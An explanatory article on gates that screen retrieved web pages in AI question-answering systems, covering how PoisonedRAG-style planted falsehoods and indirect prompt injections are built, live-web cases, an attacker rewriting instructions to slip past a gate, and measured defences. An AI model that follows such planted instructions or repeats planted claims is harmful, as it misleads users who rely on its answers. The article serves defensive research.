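# Relation gates against poisoned web evidence: what they stop and why they block correct answers

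## How planted web pages change an answer, and what a relation gate checks

A relation gate is a component of a question-answering system that classifies how a web page bears on a question. Depending on the result, it passes the page to a language model, drops it, or makes the system abstain (decline to answer). The gate is meant to protect against planted pages, which an attacker has written or altered to appear in search results and change the answer. "Relation gate" is a descriptive term, not the name of an established product or method, and researchers who build such components use other terms, such as "retrieval gate" and "adjudicator".

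Such a gate can fail by letting a planted page through or by blocking an answer that a reliable page plainly states. How often each happens depends on how the system finds its pages and what the gate looks for in them.

### From a question to an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model pages from a search before it answers. This lets it cover events later than its training data and lets readers check the answer against the pages. But the model is then working from text that the system's operator did not write.

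Suppose a user asks where the Varn Mapping Agency, a fictional public body, has its headquarters. The right answer is Eastmere. The system searches a collection of texts, usually web pages cut into passages. In the common design that Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe, one encoder turns the question Q into a vector (a list of numbers), another does the same for every text T, and the retriever scores each text by the similarity of the two vectors:

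S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders, and Sim is a measure such as the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Other systems score texts by the words they share with the question. *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (Ghadamyari and Habibi, 2026) uses BM25, a standard formula of that kind. Either way, the system ranks the texts by score and keeps the top k (often five or ten), and the model writes its answer using only the question and those k texts.

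For the agency question, let k be five, and let these pages make the cut:

- The agency's own page, which gives the headquarters as Eastmere.
- An irrelevant page, about a software company with a similar name.
- A background page, which covers the agency's history and its maps but never mentions where it is based.
- A wrong-city page, which an attacker has planted and which gives the headquarters as Westholt.
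- An instruction page, a forum thread about the agency to which an attacker has added a line telling any AI system that reads it to answer "Westholt".

A gate can sit at several points along this path. Before the cut, it screens a longer list of candidates, and when it drops one, the next in the ranking moves up. After the cut, between the retriever and the model, it judges fewer pages, which takes less computation, but nothing replaces the pages it drops. Ghadamyari and Habibi tested both positions. A gate can also check the model's draft answer and withhold it if the pages do not support it.

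### Instructions and falsehoods

The wrong-city page and the instruction page push the answer towards the same city, by different routes.

The instruction page is a case of indirect prompt injection, in which a retrieved page contains instructions to the model that the user did not give. The attack is possible because the model receives the operator's rules, the user's question and the pages as one stretch of text, and may treat a sentence from a page as an instruction to follow.

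The wrong-city page is an example of data poisoning. An older meaning of the term is corrupting a model's training data, which is a separate problem. In a retrieval system, the attacker adds documents to the collection being searched and leaves the retriever and the model unchanged. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) defines the poisoned collection as D′ = D ∪ D_poi, where D is the original collection and D_poi is the set of documents the attacker has crafted. That definition also covers pages that contain instructions. For thinking about gates, it is more useful to limit data poisoning to false or misleading claims in the pages that a system searches.

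Altered facts need to be distinguished from injected instructions because a detector of instructions looks for things such as text addressed to an AI or a command to disregard earlier orders. The wrong-city page contains nothing like that. Its key sentence has the same form as the one on the agency's own page, with Eastmere changed to Westholt. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The paper's detector caught 100% of injected instructions, but in-place edits such as swapping one named entity for another remained hard to detect.

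Some attackers want the model to refuse to answer rather than give a wrong answer. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) classes attacks that aim for a refusal, such as "I don't know", as denial of service. A gate that abstains whenever it detects something suspicious would produce that refusal, perhaps with less effort from the attacker than a model without the gate would require.

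### The PoisonedRAG demonstration

PoisonedRAG made data poisoning of retrieval systems a research subject. In this attack, a planted text must meet two conditions. The retriever has to return it for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model has to give the attacker's answer when it reads the text (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues wrote each text in two parts, one for each condition. In the version that assumes no access to the retriever, the first part is the question itself, because the retriever looks for text similar to the question. The second part is a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that presents the false answer as fact. In their stock example, the false answer is that Tim Cook is the head of OpenAI.

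The attack added five poisoned texts for each of 100 target questions to a collection of 2,681,468 clean texts from Wikipedia. The questions came from Natural Questions, a standard benchmark of factual questions. For each question, the retriever passed the top five texts to Google's PaLM 2, which wrote the answer. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. Without the attack, it had answered 70% of them correctly.

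The comparisons show that an attack's success depends both on whether the planted text is retrieved and on whether it leads the model to the attacker's answer. Text containing only the question was retrieved every time but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. The false passage without the question produced it only 69% of the time, because the retriever often failed to return the passage. Planted instructions, with the question included to help retrieval, produced it 62% of the time. On these questions, the false passage alone therefore did slightly better than the instructions, although it was retrieved less often. False passages filled 48% of the places in the top five, and instruction texts filled 73%.

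The attack's 97% success rate comes from a test in which the attacker planted five texts and the system read five. On average, 4.8 of the five it read were planted. Even a gate that never made a mistake would have had almost nothing to pass on if it were placed after the cut to five texts. When Zou and colleagues let the system read 50 texts, about a tenth of them planted, the success rate fell to 41%, which is a large drop but still surprisingly high for such a small share of planted texts.

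A later re-test in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern. The same attack had a 62% success rate on Natural Questions, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. When they added more texts containing the correct answer to the collection, the rate fell to 11% with a medium dose and 3% with a large one, and most of the planted texts dropped out of the top results. The threat therefore seems greatest for questions on which few honest pages exist. A question about the headquarters of a small agency is probably more at risk than one about the capital of France.

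### Planted text on the live web

PoisonedRAG was a laboratory attack on a fixed collection. On the open web, an attacker must first get the system to retrieve a page, which is hard. Chang, Bao and colleagues found in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that searches with natural questions never returned ordinary injected text in any of 11 standard search collections.

Some web pages already contain instructions planted for AI systems. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for such instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google's researchers matched known phrases, had the Gemini model classify the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, lines meant to keep AI systems off a site, and a smaller number of attempts to steal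 data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no page counts with that percentage, and the archive leaves out most social media, so the figure is evidence that malicious attempts are increasing, but not of how common they are. Google judged the attacks it saw to be unsophisticated.

The false matches at the start of the scan may be the more useful finding for gate design. Most of the first matches were harmless research papers, blog posts and security articles that discuss prompt injection and quote examples of it. A gate that checks only wording would drop these pages, even when a user asks about prompt injection and they are the best sources.

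The security firm Forcepoint searched for live examples at about the same time. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes one that specified a complete PayPal transaction for any AI agent able to make payments. Others hid their text from human visitors by shrinking it to a single pixel or making it nearly transparent. Neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling.

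Planted falsehoods are harder to count, because there is no phrase to search for. One case is public because the person responsible, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain, reported it himself. In February 2026 he put a page on his own website that named him among the best hot-dog eaters in technology journalism. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. According to Gizmodo, both later stopped. This is one anecdote, on a question where hardly any honest page could have competed, but the laboratory results suggest that planted pages would cause trouble under that condition.

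*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. Across 176 questions in 11 topics, between 17% and 23% of the URLs that three open-source agents retrieved were on sites where anyone can post, most often Reddit. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same few pages for different questions on a topic. An attacker who adds a comment to one of those pages does not need to get a new page ranked or know what the user will ask.

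The researchers simulated this without touching the live web. They intercepted the search results and appended about 13 words, promoting a fictional product or business, to the snippet of the page that came up most often. One of the additions told readers to choose an invented restaurant for Mexican food near Austin. Once an agent had received the altered snippet, its report mentioned the invented name in 38% to 51% of cases, depending on the agent. The agents did not always receive it, so the rate over all runs is lower. For the agent Co-STORM:

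Pr[mention] = Pr[snippet returned] × Pr[mention given return] = 60.6% × 50.6% ≈ 30.7%

The overall rate ranged from 22% to 37% across the three agents. These numbers may not apply to the best current products, because all three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers could not attack commercial systems without polluting the real web.

The planted snippets read as slightly more fluent than genuine posts, so a filter for odd or garbled text would have kept the planted ones. The restaurant sentence is grammatically an instruction, but it addresses someone looking for a place to eat, so it falls outside what a detector of instructions to an AI is meant to stop.

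### The relations a gate can test

A gate may compare a page with the question, with a candidate answer, or with the model that will read it. The labels researchers use are easier to understand once you know which comparison each one refers to.

A page can be irrelevant to the question, on topic without answering it, or directly answering, which means it states an answer, true or false. The last two labels are easy to confuse. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026), an evaluation of small models built for quick yes-or-no decisions, uses the question "Does the passage contain information that helps answer the question?" The reply could reasonably be yes for the background page, which confirms that the agency exists and what it does but names no city. The distinction matters because models do not reliably abstain when the pages don't provide the answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own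 Errors?* (2026), which supplied models with on-topic text lacking the right answer, the Nemotron model gave an answer in 98.6% of its responses and abstained in under 1%.

A page can support a candidate answer, contradict it or leave it open. Researchers call this three-way classification natural language inference (NLI). The candidate may be the model's draft or a claim that the gate has taken from one of the pages. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) adds a label for mixed evidence, which supports one part of a claim and challenges another. Supported claims pass, and all others go back to their author for review. In *SAFE-MR* (2026), a design for detecting rumours, a classifier labels each piece of evidence as supporting, refuting or irrelevant, while conflict is treated as a relation between two pieces of evidence about the same claim. In the agency example,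 that relation holds between the agency's own page and the wrong-city page.

The comparison with the model yields one label, instructing, and a page can carry it along with any of the others.

| Page | Relation to the question | Relation to the candidate "Eastmere" | Instructs the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own page | Directly answering | Supports | No |
| Irrelevant page | Irrelevant | Leaves open | No |
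| Background page | On topic without answering | Leaves open | No |
| Wrong-city page | Directly answering | Contradicts | No |
| Instruction page | On topic without answering | Leaves open | Yes |

If the candidate were "Westholt", the agency's own page and the wrong-city page would swap entries in the third column. Their entries in the other two columns are identical. None of these relations establishes whether a page is true, so a gate needs other information to favour Eastmere. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, makes a similar distinction between checks on how evidence relates to a claim and checks on whether the evidence is trustworthy.

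Actual gates test only some of these relations. Ghadamyari and Habibi built a gate that checks whether each page instructs an AI, whether it is filler or engineered to mislead, and whether it is relevant to the query. It uses only the first two checks to decide whether a page passes. They recorded the relevance scores but left their use to later work.

### Measuring what a gate does

Most gates produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the gate acts. Each threshold is an operating point, with its own rates of stopped attacks and blocked answers. Five measures describe it:

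- Attack success rate = attacked questions on which the system does or says what the attacker wanted ÷ all attacked questions
- False-block rate for pages = harmless pages that the gate drops ÷ all harmless pages that it judges
- False-block rate for questions = correctly answerable questions on which the gate makes the system abstain ÷ all correctly answerable questions
- Coverage = questions that the system answers ÷ all questions
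- Accuracy on answered questions = correct answers ÷ questions that the system answers

A question counts as correctly answerable if at least one of the retrieved pages states the right answer.

Papers use different denominators for attack success rates, so comparing rates across papers is close to worthless without knowing which one each paper used. Zou and colleagues divide by all target questions. Ghadamyari and Habibi divide by the 986 of their 1,000 questions for which the retriever returned the attack page. In the Cornell Tech study by Zhang and colleagues, the attack success rate against the same agent is 31% under the first convention and 51% under the second.

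The same false-block rate for pages can also go with different false-block rates for questions. Three of the five pages about the agency are harmless. If the gate drops only one of these three, its false-block rate for pages is one in three, whichever page it drops. Losing the irrelevant page does not harm the answer, but losing the agency's own page leaves the system without the only page that names Eastmere.

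Abstaining can improve some of the measures even when the system gives fewer correct answers. Suppose an operator tests a system on 100 attacked questions, each with one page that states the right answer. Without a gate, the system gets 70 right and gives the attacker's answer to the other 30. With a cautious gate, it abstains on 50, gets 48 right and gives the attacker's answer to two. Attack success drops from 30% to 2%, and accuracy on answered questions rises from 70% to 96%. But coverage halves, the false-block rate for questions is 50%, and users get 48 correct answers instead of 70. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which none of the five measures accounts for.

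An example from medicine shows how many correct answers a gate can block. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) reports that a gated model for extracting relations from medical notes scored 100% on the questions it answered, but it answered only six of 150. The ungated model answered all 150 with 74% accuracy, or 111 correct answers. The gated model answered so few because the labels used to teach the gate what evidence looks like were defective. The accuracy figure alone gave no reason to look for the defect.

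## The case for checking each page against the question

The main argument for screening pages first is that a page that never reaches the model cannot change its answer. Measures that leave the page in place are weak by comparison. Ghadamyari and Habibi tried the simplest one, a sentence in the prompt telling the model not to follow instructions in the retrieved text, and attack success fell only from 30.9% to 27.9%. With the same sentence in the prompt, attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against the more capable Llama-3.3-70B, about twice the rate for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, perhaps because a model that is better at following its user's instructions is also better at following an attacker's.

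A gate is also easy to audit because it scores every page against the same question. When it removes a good page, the operator can find the score responsible and adjust the question or the threshold. The check no longer needs a large language model to write out a verdict on every page, because a recent kind of model can return the verdict alone.

### Typed decision models

A typed decision model takes a text and a question with a fixed list of allowed answers, and returns a probability for each answer without generating text. The best known is Jev, which the company TypeSafe released on 15 September 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 papers from the first nine days after that release and traces most of the idea to older methods, such as models that re-rank search results by scoring "yes" against "no" for each one. The main differences are that the caller can define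 new answers with every request and ask several questions about a text at once.

Suppose a gate checks the wrong-city page against the claim that the Varn Mapping Agency has its headquarters in Eastmere. The request could look like this:

- **Text:** the claim, followed by the page.
- **Question:** Judging only from the page, how does it bear on the claim?
- **Allowed answers:** "supported" (the page states or implies the claim), "contradicted" (the page states something incompatible with the claim) and "unknown" (neither).

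The model gives each allowed answer j a raw score z_j and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the formula as:

p_j = exp(z_j / T) ÷ Σ_l exp(z_l / T)

The sum runs over all the allowed answers, and T is a constant, the temperature. A higher T makes the probabilities more even. If T is 1 and the raw scores for "supported", "contradicted" and "unknown" are 0, 4 and 1 (invented figures), the probabilities are 1.7%, 93.6% and 4.7%. The gate compares one of these probabilities with its threshold.

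An ordinary language model runs its network once for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, while the open model in *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) runs its network only once for the whole request. Each question in the request ends at a reserved position, where the model scores only the allowed answers. Because the model never writes out an answer, the answer to one question cannot influence the next. TypeSafe has not published how Jev works internally.

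*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, at checking 3,000 answers against supplied evidence. Jev was right on 87.3% and Astra on 88.4%. Across the study's timing tests, Jev cost 0.36% as much as Astra and typically replied in 0.15 seconds, against 1.89. Jev fell well behind only when the judge had to work something out, by 14 points on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles, or when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. Checking whether a page places an agency in Eastmere mostly requires reading, so Jev should not fall far behind Astra at screening pages.

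However, models with similar accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested the same two models on 495 claims, each paired with a document that might support it. Balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported claims) was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra, at a 187-fold difference in cost. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while Astra accepted only 14.1%. In the test by Li and colleagues, by contrast, Jev caught as many invented answers as Astra did but rejected more of the correct ones. Operators therefore have to test such a gate on the kind of text it will handle to know whether it will let too much through or block too much.

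Two weaknesses matter especially for a gate, since attackers write some of what it reads. Tang and Zheng review a study in which Xu added text optimised to mislead without changing the right answer. It flipped 61.4% of Jev's initially correct decisions, compared with 2.2% for a neutral addition. Jev is also sensitive to the names of the answers. When Sun and colleagues swapped "yes" and "no" so that each carried the other's definition, Jev's ability to rank the cases fell from 0.815 to 0.581 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) addresses the same problem. An operator who attaches a careful definition of "contradicted" to a vague label such as "bad" may get a gate that responds to the label instead of the definition.

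Tang and Zheng also caution that reading probabilities in this way has not yet made any model more accurate than a comparable ordinary one, so the case for using typed decision models as gates rests on speed and price.

### Screening for instructions

Ghadamyari and Habibi tested several open typed decision models as gates, without further training. Their main one, Kev-4B, scores each page for instructions to an AI, for filler or manipulation, and for relevance to the query. In the main injection test, the gate drops a page if its instruction score is above 0.5 or its filler or manipulation score is above 0.95. If the instruction score is between 0.35 and 0.5, the page stays, but the answering model must cite a source for every sentence of its answer. Nothing checks those citations, and the gate lets through any page it fails to score. The gate did not use the relevance score in this test,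 so the comparison between page and question, which is the appeal of this kind of gate, did not affect which pages it dropped. The results are therefore evidence for screening pages one at a time, and only indirect evidence for relation labels.

The researchers took 1,000 questions from Reddit threads and rebuilt each thread as a forum-style web page. To make each attack page, they inserted an instruction into the page relevant to the question, in one of nine places, including visible text, invisible page elements and image descriptions. Each instruction asked for something a program could detect in the answer, such as a marker word, a product promotion or a change of language. The retriever passed five passages to Llama-3.1-8B. The collection also held 300 harmless pages with instructions for human readers, which a crude gate would misclassify as attacks. The retriever returned 186 passages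 from these pages.

| Defence | Attack success rate | False-block rate for harmless instruction pages | Unattacked questions with an answer that addressed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the prompt only | 27.9% | n/a | 87.3% |
| Published mitigations | 13.6% | n/a | 85.6% |
| Gate alone, threshold 0.5 | 16.8% | 2.2% | 89.2% |
| Mitigations and gate, threshold 0.5 | 5.7% | 2.2% | 86.2% |
| Mitigations and gate, threshold 0.35 | 2.9% | 27.4% | 85.8% |
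| Mitigations and Llama-3.3-70B as judge | 0.4% | 18.3% | 86.6% |

The published mitigations, which Guo and Wei had tested earlier, strip hidden elements from the page, convert unusual characters to ordinary ones and ask for a citation for each sentence. They stopped nearly every attack that relied on hidden text, but they made one kind of attack more effective. Instructions broken up with invisible characters had worked on only one of 109 attack pages because the model could not read them. After the mitigations removed those characters, the instructions worked on 35.

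The gate complements the mitigations because it can detect instructions in visible text. By itself it missed most instructions in image descriptions, but the clean-up removes those. The combination cut attack success from 13.6% to 5.7%, averaged over nine hiding places, several of which no longer work at all. With the combined defence, 25% of attacks in visible text still succeeded. That is probably the better figure to plan around, because an attacker who knew about the clean-up would use visible text.

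Lowering the gate's threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 halved the attack success rate, but it also raised the number of harmless instruction passages dropped from four to 51, out of 186. That is a large loss, and it makes the threshold hard to choose. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, used as a judge, stopped more attacks than Kev did at 0.35 and dropped fewer harmless pages. But it cost about ten times as much and took 1.15 seconds per passage, against 76 milliseconds for Kev. The judge also repeated the marker that the attacker wanted to see in 146 of its 1,529 replies about attack pages, which Kev cannot do because it writes no text.

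The last column of the table suggests that the gate did little harm to ordinary answers. Agreement with the top-voted human reply, a rough measure of correctness, was also steady, at 50.1% with the mitigations and 51.4% with the gate added. But both measures come from questions without an attack page. On attacked questions, the page that contained the instruction was also the relevant page, so dropping it also removed any honest answer it contained. The study did not measure how many correct answers were lost this way. In the agency example nothing would be lost, because the forum thread never mentioned the headquarters. If an attacker had added the same line to the agency's own page, the gate would have removed the only page that names Eastmere.

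The choice of model also matters a great deal, so Kev's results don't show that typed decision models in general make good gates. Ghadamyari and Habibi measured how often each gate scored an attack passage above another passage. Kev did so 94% of the time when reading the page's HTML code and 87% when reading plain text. Von, another typed decision model, did so only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers added a third, Laya, to the mitigations, the share of unattacked questions that received an answer addressing them fell from 85.6% to 73.7%.

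One finding favours the approach more generally. The researchers let an attacker rewrite the instruction on each of 200 pages up to eight times, seeing Kev's score and the system's answer after each attempt. Every page ended up below the 0.35 threshold, so the gate caught none of them. Yet attacks succeeded only 3.5% of the time with the gate in place, compared with 6.5% for the original instructions. To get past the gate, the attacker had to stop addressing the AI, and the model then mostly stopped following the instructions.

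This protection may not extend to attacks that work without the agent following an instruction. For example, the restaurant recommendation planted in the Cornell Tech study was addressed to human readers from the start and still appeared in the agents' reports.

Ghadamyari and Habibi acknowledge that their harmless instruction pages come from only eight templates, so the false-block rate could be quite different on the real web. They also did not test attackers who know the gate's internal weights, have more attempts, or use a better rewriting model.

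### Filtering before or after the cut

The second test in the same study used fake pages and shows how much a gate's position matters. Ghadamyari and Habibi took 200 questions from MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries. Each question came with ten original passages, and the researchers added as many as 20 clickbait pages written by a language model. The retriever ranked this pool and passed the top ten to Llama-3.1-8B, which used them to write an answer. With no fake pages in the pool, 84% of the answers were correct.

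| Position of the gate (threshold 0.5) | Accuracy, one third of pool fake | Accuracy, two thirds of pool fake |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 44% | 28% |
| After the cut, on the top ten only | 78% | 23% |
| Before the cut, on the whole pool | 84% | 83% |

The gate applied the same check for filler and manipulation before and after the cut. It recognised the fakes well in both positions, but the positions differed in what was left afterwards. When two thirds of the pool was fake, the fake pages outranked the genuine ones and took 92% of the top ten places. A gate after the cut removed them but could not replace them, which left the model with an average of 0.8 pages per question. With so little evidence, the model was slightly less accurate than with no gate.

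A gate placed before the cut to ten passages examined all 30 candidates. Once it had removed the 20 fakes, the ten genuine passages could fill the ten places, and only 0.5% of what the model read was fake. This requires three checks per delivered page instead of one.

When only a third of the pool was fake, about half of the top ten was still genuine, and filtering after the cut worked nearly as well as filtering before it. Filtering after the cut requires fewer checks, so it may be enough for questions with few planted pages. In PoisonedRAG, nearly all the retrieved texts were planted, so a gate would have to check pages ranked well below the cut.

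Looking further down the ranking helps only if there are unpoisoned pages to find. The test guaranteed ten such pages for every question, but outside the test there may be only one that gives the headquarters of a small agency.

The fakes in this test were also easy to spot because clickbait has a recognisable style. Half of them scored 0.92 or higher on Kev's question about filler and manipulation, while only 1.2% of the original passages scored above 0.7. In earlier work by Yu and colleagues, the synthetic pages were polished rewrites of real content, and answers stayed accurate even when such pages filled most of the results. The wrong-city page differs from both kinds because it gives one false fact in ordinary prose, so a gate has to look at what the page claims to have any chance of stopping it.

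### Comparing what pages claim

In *SeCon-RAG*, Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025) based their gate on each document's content because they thought earlier defences against poisoned collections removed useful documents along with the harmful ones.

The gate first uses a language model to reduce a document to the entities it mentions, its intent (a one-sentence summary of its main claim) and the relations between the entities. From the wrong-city page, the model might extract "Varn Mapping Agency" and "Westholt", joined by the relation "has headquarters in". The gate then filters in two stages.

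The first stage comes before retrieval and applies two tests to each document. One test groups documents by similarity and flags any that sit very close to the centre of a group, since an attacker who writes several texts for one question tends to produce near-copies. The other asks a language model to compare the document's entities and relations with those of ten documents that the researchers had checked by hand, and flags the document if they have little in common. The gate removes a document only if both tests flag it:

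D_removed = D_cluster ∩ D_semantic

This rule protects good documents that fail only one test. A legitimate page on an unusual subject may look nothing like the ten reference documents, but the rule keeps it unless it also has near-copies.

In the second stage, a language model checks each retrieved document before answering. It judges whether the document fits the intent of the question and agrees with both the other retrieved documents and the model's internal knowledge. It then uses only the documents it judges trustworthy.

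Si and colleagues tested the gate with five language models on three question sets, using a prompt injection attack and the PoisonedRAG attack at several strengths. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, an undefended system under the heaviest poisoning had 11.9% accuracy and an 81.8% attack success rate. The gate raised accuracy to 83.6% and cut attack success to 2.4%. TrustRAG, an earlier defence that also looks for clusters of similar documents, came close, with 80.9% accuracy and 2.7% attack success.

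The most encouraging results on blocked answers come from clean collections, where the system was more accurate with the gate than without it in all 15 combinations of model and question set. The gain was sometimes very large. Accuracy rose from 56% to 78% for the small Qwen-7B model on Natural Questions. Removing bad pages seems unlikely to explain that much improvement, since nobody had planted any. The second-stage prompt is a more likely explanation, because it instructs the model to combine the documents with its own knowledge, and many benchmark questions concern well-known facts that a model can recall unaided. The same gain is unlikely on a question about an obscure agency or an event after the model's training.

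A worked example in the paper also suggests how much the gate depends on the model's own knowledge. The reference documents concerned a French aircraft that disappeared in 1927, and the two texts to be scored were about the song "Can't Help Falling in Love". A text about Elvis Presley's recording received a suspicion score of 2 out of 10, and one that credited Frank Sinatra with a recording received 8. Neither text was related to the reference documents. The scores differed because the language model judged the Sinatra claim to be false and persuasively worded.

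Light poisoning was harder to stop than heavy poisoning for some models. With Qwen-7B on HotpotQA, the attack success rate was 2.3% at the heaviest dose and 21.8% at the lightest. The same problem occurred with TrustRAG. This is probably because a single planted document has no near-copies, so the cluster test cannot flag it, and the two-test rule then requires the first stage to let it through.

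When Si and colleagues removed one stage at a time, the second mattered more. With Mistral-12B under the heaviest poisoning on HotpotQA, attack success rose from 8% to 25% without the first stage and to 56% without the second. These figures need some caution because the paper also reports 68% accuracy without the second stage. The two rates add up to more than 100%, which is possible only if some answers counted as both correct and successful attacks.

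The approach calls a language model several times for each document, so it loses much of the efficiency that makes screening attractive. A batch of Natural Questions under heavy poisoning took 1.06 minutes, compared with 0.67 for TrustRAG. Si and colleagues also note that the gate depends on a hand-verified set of documents and on good extraction, which may fail on specialised texts.

### Answering only when the evidence is sufficient

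Some questions cannot be answered from any single page. If one page names an agency's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither alone answers where the agency's director was born, and a gate that judges them separately could drop both. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) therefore scores each page separately but considers all of them together when deciding whether the system may give a draft answer.

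A small classifier compares each claim c_j in the draft with each retrieved passage e_i, taking the question into account, and returns three probabilities:

p_ij = [p_ij(support), p_ij(refute), p_ij(neutral)]

The gate summarises these in several groups of features. Coverage records whether some passage supports each central claim. Relation strength includes the highest support score and the highest refutation score. A third group measures uncertainty, including disagreement and conflict between passages, and an optional fourth reflects how confident the retriever was. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) turns the features into a probability for each of three labels: supported, refuted or insufficient. The gate then calculates a final score:

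s = P(supported) − β × u

Here u combines the signs of uncertainty, and β sets their weight. The system answers only if "supported" is the most probable label and s reaches a threshold τ; otherwise it abstains. This design is easy to audit because an operator can see whether missing support, a refutation or a conflict led to the abstention.

To test SURE-RAG, Qiu and colleagues built 4,026 examples from HotpotQA. Some contained all the evidence needed for the answer. In others, the researchers removed a necessary fact, substituted passages that were on topic but inadequate, or left only irrelevant ones. In the rest, they altered the answer so that the evidence contradicted it. They scored each method by macro-F1, an average over the three labels that balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. SURE-RAG scored 0.91. Averaging the passages' scores gave 0.65, and taking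 the highest gave 0.59, because one supportive passage could hide the absence of another. GPT-4o scored 0.73 as a judge.

The gate's advantage depended heavily on retrieval scores that were a by-product of how the researchers had built the examples. When they replaced these with ordinary BM25 scores, the gate's result fell to 0.83, still well above simple averaging but below the 0.89 of a classifier that read the question, the answer and all the evidence at once. Removing the disagreement, conflict or coverage features one at a time made almost no difference.

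Abstaining reduced the number of unsafe answers but also greatly reduced coverage. When the system answered only the 30% of examples with the highest scores, 16% of its answers lacked adequate support, compared with 26% for simple averaging. At 70% coverage, 55% of its answers lacked adequate support, and it no longer did better than simple averaging. Part of that rise occurs because the test contains many examples that no system should answer. But Qiu and colleagues also report that thresholds strict enough to guarantee low risk left too little coverage to be useful.

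The gate did not transfer well to HaluBench, a collection of more natural answers with and without unsupported content. Its F1 score for detecting unsafe answers was 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that checking whether evidence is sufficient and detecting invented content are different tasks. They did not test the method on records from real systems or on long answers.

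The five pages about the Varn Mapping Agency show what this rule does to a planted falsehood. Suppose the model drafts "Eastmere" and the classifier returns these scores, which are invented for the example:

| Page | Support | Refute | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own page | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Irrelevant page | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Background page | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Wrong-city page | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
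| Instruction page | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.84 |

The highest support score and the highest refutation score are both 0.96. Qiu and colleagues define evidence with an unresolved conflict as insufficient, so the system should abstain. If P(supported) is 0.5, u is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then s = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2, which is below the threshold τ of 0.4.

Suppose the instruction page succeeds and the model drafts "Westholt". The agency's own page refutes that draft and the wrong-city page supports it. The two rows swap their support and refute scores, but the conflict is just as strong, so the system abstains again. The gate has stopped the attack without recognising the instruction. But the same conflict also made it withhold the correct draft, so the user never learns what the agency's page plainly states.

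By definition, the rule should work this way. It is less certain whether the trained gate would follow it, because no test condition combined a passage supporting the answer with one refuting it. That may be why removing the conflict feature made so little difference.

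## The case for checking pages against one another

When two pages contradict each other, a system can still answer if other pages support one of them. The wording of the wrong-city page doesn't reveal that it is false, but if an attacker plants one such page among ten, up to nine honest pages may contradict it. Several systems use agreement between pages as their main signal. They differ in whether they compare whole answers or single sentences, and in what they do when pages disagree.

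### Answering from each page separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which its designers describe as the first defence with a mathematical guarantee against planted pages. A language model answers the question from each page separately, and the system then combines the answers. A planted page can therefore corrupt only the answer written from it. In an ordinary system, the model reads all the pages together, so one planted instruction can take over the whole answer.

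For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. Suppose an attacker can plant k′ of the k retrieved pages. If the leading answer among the other k − k′ pages is ahead of the runner-up by more than k′ votes, the attacker cannot change the result. With ten pages and one planted, a six-to-two lead among the other nine is safe, but the planted page could turn a four-to-three lead into a tie.

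Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Eastmere" and "The agency is based in Eastmere" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards those that appear fewer than μ times:

μ = min(α × n, β)

Here n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, the researchers set α to 0.2 and β to 3. The model then answers the question again using only the surviving keywords.

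On 100 questions about recent news, using the small model Mistral-7B, the keyword version of RobustRAG was right 71% of the time without an attack, compared with 69% for the undefended system. One page with a planted instruction cut the undefended system's accuracy to 5%. RobustRAG's accuracy was 72% under the same attack, though it gave the attacker's answer to 15% of the questions. The guarantee covered only 38% of the questions, and a better-designed page might still succeed on the rest.

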